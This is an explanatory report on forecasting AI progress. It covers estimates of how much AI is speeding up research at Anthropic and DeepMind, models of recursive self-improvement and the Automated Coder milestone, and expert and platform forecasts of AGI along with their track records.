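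In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems. The private version of the risk report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

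In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion because Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but less confidently, because its models had come close to the maximum score on its best task-based tests.

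In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Based on the public figures, this is a closer call than she suggests. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR compared against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the threshold could apply before the pace has doubled.

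### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more computing power and organizational investment.

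Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this on 29 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, was a major factor in the quality and quick release of the Gemini 4 models. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

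Both statements can be true, because AI can do much of the research without speeding up progress. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last and the staff has grown by half, AI has to make each researcher a third more productive just to keep the pace steady. AI would then be a major factor in the result, but the capability index would still rise in a straight line. A faster release schedule isn't evidence that the index is rising faster either, since a company can turn one advance into several products. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen something change after October, though six weeks is a short time for that.

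DeepMind's report doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic either. The two companies may use AI differently, and if nostalgebraist is right that each company speeds up when it adopts a new training method, their trends would bend in different years. Moderate acceleration would also be hard to detect in a year of noisy scores. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 even though it was studying Anthropic from the inside.

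### Trials, surveys and lines of code

Before these assessments, most of the evidence was about individual workers, and the best-known experiment found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools they used are long out of date, but the trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies their output or speed.

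METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but had trouble recruiting developers who were willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were refusing to take part for this reason, and that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimates how much AI speeds up developers. This problem will get worse as AI improves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

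Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own judgement. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

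Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing productivity gains from AI. In November 2025 the median among heavy users was 2x, according to a LessWrong post by wunan, and by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 the company's survey found a gain of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, the average answer from staff was about 12x, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

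Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2 times for the company's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

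In a simple version of the argument, a researcher initially spends half their time coding and half on other work, and research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If the researcher now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, the factor falls to √4, or 2.

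Kwa assumed for the sake of the calculation that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and the result depends on that assumption. One of Kwa's readers described using easier coding to test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Still, the increase in code is too large to fit a strict bottleneck, in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. With such a bottleneck, someone who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their useful code, even if coding took no time.

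### When does the loop sustain itself?

A one-off doubling of the pace of AI research is very different from an intelligence explosion. When I. J. Good argued for an explosion in 1965, he left open how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists summarize that difficulty in a single number, $r$.

Let $R$ be all the research effort so far, and let $A$ be the quality of the software, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose that

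$$A = R^r$$

so that doubling the total research ever done multiplies software quality by $2^r$. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Better software then does more research per day, and effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA = kR^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant. If $r$ is 1, quality grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If $r$ is below 1, quality keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. Real software can't become infinitely good, so some limit would have to stop the growth before then.

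Doubling $A$ requires multiplying $R$ by $2^{1/r}$, and research goes twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

| $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | about 510 years |
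| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 4.9 months | 4 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |

Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. $r$ is hard to measure because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so the data don't cleanly separate their effects.

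The equation also assumes that research needs only AI labour, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that effort depends on labour to the power $a$ and on experimental computing power to the power $1-a$. If the chips are fixed, $R$ grows in proportion to $R^{ar}$, so an explosion requires $ar$ to exceed 1. If $a$ is one half, $r$ would have to be above 2. A middling estimate of $r$, such as 1.2, makes $ar$ equal to 0.6, so progress slows down. Better algorithms recover some of this loss by letting the same chips run more experiments. Slow experiments have a similar effect to fixed chips, because if testing a design takes a three-month training run, faster thinking doesn't shorten the run.

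If labour and chips were strict complements, meaning that more of one was useless without more of the other, extra AI labour would soon add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 using data from four AI companies. They found that labour could substitute for computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that assumed experiments must grow along with the largest models. In July 2026, Whitfill and METR's Tom Cunningham published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, described in METR's *Notes* as a discussion of a new model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

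Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds some new evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic about each of the loop's three links. The link from better AI to more research labour looks much stronger than he had thought. For the link from labour to total research effort, he reasons that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while only its labour grew faster, which rules out the view that computing power already limits everything. The link from research effort to better AI looks a little stronger than before. To anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration, this last link should look stronger still, because existing effort must then have paid off better than expected.

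Davidson still thinks the result "could go either way", because computing power could become the limit later on. Some algorithms may also become useful, or even discoverable, only with larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the supporting details are again redacted. Even if the feedback loop never takes off, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts the world can handle even that pace.

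### Could it lead to superintelligence within a year?

Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She began by working out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole increase in pace must come from algorithms. Suppose each had contributed half of the old progress. For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress must rise from half of the old total to one and a half times that total, which is three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

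Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a two- to threefold increase in progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the increase. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. That is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff reported about 12.

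The 12 comes from emoji votes on Slack, and the 10 is very sensitive to METR's estimate, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The next table repeats her calculation for other values that METR reported. It assumes that algorithms and training compute contributed equally to the old progress, and it leaves out the final adjustment for easy improvements.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required uplift to labour |
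|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The required uplift also depends on how labour and experiments are weighted. For a threefold speed-up in algorithms, it is 9 with equal weights, about 5 if labour has an exponent of 0.7, and nearly 40 if the exponent is 0.3.

Reaching superintelligence within a year also requires the speed-up to keep growing quickly. Suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and the speed doubles again with each additional year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. The total stays within twelve months however many years' worth are added. If the speed doubles only after every four years' worth of progress, that limit is four years instead. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the coming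 year brings two years' worth of progress.

METR's main estimate resembles the last of these cases, with scores rising steadily along a steeper line since October 2025. But a rise that is still steepening could produce similar scores over so short a period, and dprkay suspects it did. By Cotra's own reasoning, though, growing uplift doesn't show that progress is accelerating. She argues AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the pace at two, because each improvement takes more work than the last. Her extrapolation requires uplift to grow faster than that.

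People still do part of the work, which limits how much AI can speed up research. If they have to do a twentieth of it at their old speed, research can't go more than twenty times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. The AI labour also needs chips and money. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, the company's researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, roughly double the figure five weeks earlier. OpenAI's true costs may be a tenth of that, but even then it could afford only a few more doublings unless AI becomes much cheaper to run.

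The extrapolation is also based on an index of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader abilities. An AI that keeps improving quickly on such tasks might soon do most of the engineering at an AI company and still fall short of superintelligence. A superintelligence would also have to excel in fields where the company has few tests to train it on.

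## How are arrival dates calculated?

Forecasters usually date an AI milestone by estimating how fast some quantity is growing and what level of it would mean the milestone has arrived. They can roughly measure the growth rate, but mostly have to guess the level. The AI Futures Project does this in the most detail. Its model has 33 parameters by METR's count, and the project set many of them by judgement. The simplest version of the calculation puts the Automated Coder milestone in about May 2028, and defensible changes to two of its inputs move that to May 2027 or May 2029.

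### Comparing computers with brains

In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, she drew on six biological comparisons, including one with the computation that all animals did over the course of evolution. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithms forward to estimate when companies could afford enough computation.

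In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, credits Cotra's report with predicting the current AI boom but thinks its headline date, around the 2050s, is no longer plausible. In a passage that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but that her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over ten years, algorithms would become 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second.

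Suppose a system needs a million times as much computation as the largest model of 2020, and companies double their training compute every year. If algorithms improve at the rate Cotra assumed, the system arrives after more than 14 years. At the true rate, it arrives in less than eight. She based her low rate mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones.

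*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part of calculating an arrival date is estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this estimate seriously wrong. Nobody can check the estimate directly until someone builds an AGI.

Later models kept the brain-based requirement but included AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model first gave 2040 for AGI, and the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the wider economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work. This raises output, which pays for more investment. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034.

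### The AI Futures Model

By 2025 the AI Futures Project thought benchmark trends were better evidence than comparisons with the human brain about how much computation a milestone requires. Its model, published that December, measures all AI progress on one scale, effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines this as the computation a given level of performance would require if algorithms had not improved. If a company triples the computing power it uses for training and its algorithms become five times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

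Training compute is an input to the model, and the authors project it separately. The model's main work is to calculate the efficiency of the software, $S$, which grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = q\,S^{1-\beta}$$

where $q$ is the research effort going on at the time. The exponent $\beta$ equals $1/r$ in the notation of the previous section, so each doubling of $S$ takes $2^\beta$ times as much effort as the last. Growth in effective compute raises $q$, which closes the feedback loop. The same equations apply throughout, but the authors divide the process into three stages.

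In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. At first, the remaining human work and the supply of chips limit how much this automation helps. The stage ends with the Automated Coder. By default the S-curve levels off at 105%, because a curve that levelled off at 100% would never quite get there, and the authors think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some coding tasks forever. METR calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary".

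In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Eli Lifland's median estimate in December was that the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when its taste matches the best human researcher's. AI can reach this milestone soon after the first stage if it already has good taste when it masters coding, but a company short of chips for experiments would take longer.

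The third stage is takeoff, when AI does all the research. More coding ability hardly matters by then, so the speed depends mostly on how fast research taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. If taste improves enough with each doubling of efficiency to outweigh the factor of $2^\beta$, the doublings keep getting shorter. With Lifland's median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. But across many runs of the model with settings drawn from a range, the doublings get shorter in 38% of them. Some of the other runs still reach superintelligence because the supply of chips keeps growing.

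Daniel Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model that much for timelines, and trusts it even less for takeoff. The authors describe the step from research skill to general ability, which Tadepalli disputes, as very rough.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The first version based this estimate on time horizons alone. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue, and each author now averages the three using their own weights.

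The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would have. Its advantages are that METR measures horizons and that they reflect coding ability directly, but nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be. In December, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or about ten doublings, so at four months per doubling, requiring the longer horizon makes the predicted date almost three and a half years later.

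The shape of the trend matters even more. AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the authors expect each doubling to come more easily than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed a steady exponential instead, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of recent years. METR found that changing the one parameter that controls this shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

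The choice of tasks adds another uncertainty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. If horizons double every four months, the factor of 20 alone equals about 17 months of progress.

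The authors give uplift the most weight. It is closer to what the milestone means, since a company that codes 20 times as fast with AI is near the point of preferring AI to its engineers. It also depends less on whether the trend curves upward. Its weakness is that the data come largely from people's estimates of their own speed.

Revenue is easy to measure and reflects what customers will pay for. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. However, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. It is also unclear how much revenue an AI company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the middle of the estimated range, a tenfold error in that revenue figure moves the arrival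 date by 15 months.

An older version of the revenue method ignored AI capabilities. It started from revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and assumed this would multiply by 4.1 each year, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this projection some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

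### Working through the uplift calculation

The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every $d$ months, the time until uplift reaches the target is

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_\text{target}-1}{U_\text{now}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table compares this result with those from other inputs.

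| Uplift in August 2026 | Target | Doubling time | Time needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target makes the least difference to the arrival date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Each halving of the starting gain adds one doubling time, and the whole wait is proportional to the doubling time.

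The second row comes close to taking Anthropic's staff surveys at face value. According to the AI Futures Project, reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly because he respects the opinions of Lifland and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, though the starting point is too high. But the surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

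The third row uses 1.2, the top of the 1.04 to 1.2 range from METR's later trial of developers. METR considers this range too low, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Even a starting value of 1.04 gives an Automated Coder in spring 2030, which makes the method look more robust than it is. Someone who thinks AI still gives programmers almost no help has little reason to believe that help is doubling every five months. With a doubling time of ten months, the same starting value gives early 2034.

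### How the authors' forecasts moved

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for AGI | 2030 for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | late 2029 for an Automated Coder | mid-2032 for an Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher |

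Every row except the first and last uses the Automated Coder as its milestone. The first uses a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable, and the last uses a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is much more capable than an Automated Coder, so the November change is larger than it appears in the table.

In December 2025 the forecasters moved to later dates, mostly because they had repaired their model. With Lifland's median settings, the old version put a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving early AI less credit for speeding up research. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have permanently doubled the growth of efficiency. It also had a bug that overstated AI's help in the years before the milestone. Three other changes added about a year each: slower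 projected growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the chips that experiments need, and changes to other settings. *The Guardian* covered the revision under a headline about an expert delaying the "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says such reports contained substantial errors.

By April 2026 new evidence had reversed much of the change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited METR's revised time horizons and strong results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his judgement of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

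In August, the two new methods gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method. The forecasters became somewhat more confident but barely changed their median dates. Kokotajlo moved his forward by an extra month because events seemed to be progressing at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

Since August 2026, the authors' dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for government action and other deliberate delays, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none.

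METR then assessed Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Now all the authors thought one was likely to arrive in 2027.

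They estimated the new date in several ways. Extending progress in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the settings. Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation gave late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. They also used the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implied slower growth than most of those runs showed.

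Discarding the runs that don't match November's figure is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is right and its settings were slightly off. If the model is wrong, the remaining runs may have matched for the wrong reasons and may predict later figures poorly. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

Tadepalli questions whether AI caused most of the speed-up. METR had ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have been foolish not to buy more experiment compute as its researchers became more productive. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that twice the expected amount of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That is about a quarter of the increase METR found, so AI could still account for most of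 the rest, but every November extrapolation would start lower. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but warned against overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Where the method could go wrong

The authors acknowledge that only some of their settings are based on data, but their critics also have to rely on judgement. Tadepalli doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, because he calculates that the company would then rather lose 98% of them than its best models. He cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the latest AI. From this he calculates a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about the latest AI compared with GPT-5.2, not with no AI at all, so the survey understates the total speed-up. One forecaster commenting on the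 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first claimed to hold views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked and found this was wrong, and admitted that the views weren't very stable on reflection.

The estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue are less independent than Kokotajlo implied when he found it striking that they "independently" gave similar dates. The same few people chose the settings for all three, and all three use the same projections of computing power and research staff. The uplift and revenue estimates both rely on evidence from Anthropic, which was having an exceptional year. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. The surprise in November came despite the estimates' agreement in August.

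A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa is a better test. It has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste. The share of research that AI can do, $f$, follows an S-curve and never reaches 100%. Research labour is multiplied by $1/(1-f)$, so automating half of the work doubles it and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, his estimate for early 2026, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years across that range.

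Kwa's median for 99% automation is 2032. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require horizons to become infinite. But he built it in about 15 hours and took its settings partly from other timelines models, so it could repeat their mistakes. He also doubts that anyone could test it against past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The same problem affects every model whose main prediction is that AI will speed up its own development.

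All these models leave out things that could matter. The model doesn't treat training data separately, and Lifland thinks a shortage of it would delay the Automated Coder a little. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, suspects AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill, so that companies can't safely hand over the work. Until August the model also ignored the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms, which had made very fast takeoffs look too likely. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. If AI helped to design and manufacture chips, a takeoff that stalled for lack of computing power might not stall for long. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

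## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

As a group, AI experts still expect AGI around the middle of the century. The newest panel, in spring 2026, gave a median of 2050. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Forecasting platforms and the AI Futures Project expect AGI much sooner. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. On questions that now have answers, most forecasters since 2025 have underestimated AI's abilities, while some of the best-known public predictions gave dates that were too early.

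### The 2026 expert panel

The expert panel's median year of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that it happens. Multiplying the answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is some years after 2050. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

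The same survey asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The total of 35% is the panel's closest equivalent to a forecast of transformative AI. It is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2040 implied by the panel's answers. Some experts may expect AI to transform the world before it meets the institute's strict definition of AGI. The difference could also arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a median, and a few very high answers raise an average more than a median.

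Forecasts of what a panel will later agree on can be scored, but they are easy to misread. The institute once reported such forecasts as the probability of rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects the panel to agree once the facts are in, should guess that hardly anyone will choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording but said its main findings stood.

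### 2047 for every task, 2116 for every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey took place in autumn 2023, and 15% of those contacted took part. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The instructions for both were to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

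Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average chance of machines outperforming people at every task reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For occupations, it reached 50% by 2116.

The gap makes little sense if people read the questions literally, because machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers in turn, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs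 may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have taken adoption into account despite instructions not to. Even Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

The gap has appeared in every survey of the series. In the earliest, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 respondents (21% of those contacted) put full automation of labour 122 years away. Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years reached 50% at 34 years. The 2047 figure combines answers to both formats.

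In the 2022 survey, the forecast for when AI would be able to do every task was 2060. The 2023 survey moved it 13 years earlier, after a change of only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but found no sign that this changed the results much. Forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date with even odds came one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it came later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their expectations about what it would do next.

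### Platforms and their criteria

The Metaculus forecast of about 2033 is about 17 years earlier than the expert panel's median. Part of that difference comes from the criteria. Forecasting platforms must be able to tell whether an event has happened, so they replace "AGI" with a list of checkable achievements. Metaculus has separate criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI, and platforms' criteria sometimes include robotics. Sarma and colleagues argue that such narrow targets are easier to reach than broad AGI, which probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

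Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but this doesn't show that it can predict when AGI will arrive. Real-money markets have further problems with distant events. Anyone who bets on 2040 has to tie up money until then, and a few wealthy traders with a stake in AI could move the price if hardly anyone else is trading.

Forecasts without criteria are even harder to judge. The investor Nathan Benaich's October 2026 *State of AI Report* ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich does at least grade his own predictions. Of the previous year's ten, two came true, five partly came true and three failed.

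### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd compared recent forecasts, including those he made as a member of the expert panel, with what happened. The table lists some of the clearest misses.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
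| Superforecasters: $90 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: a famous unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last row refers to problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve one. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, but Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

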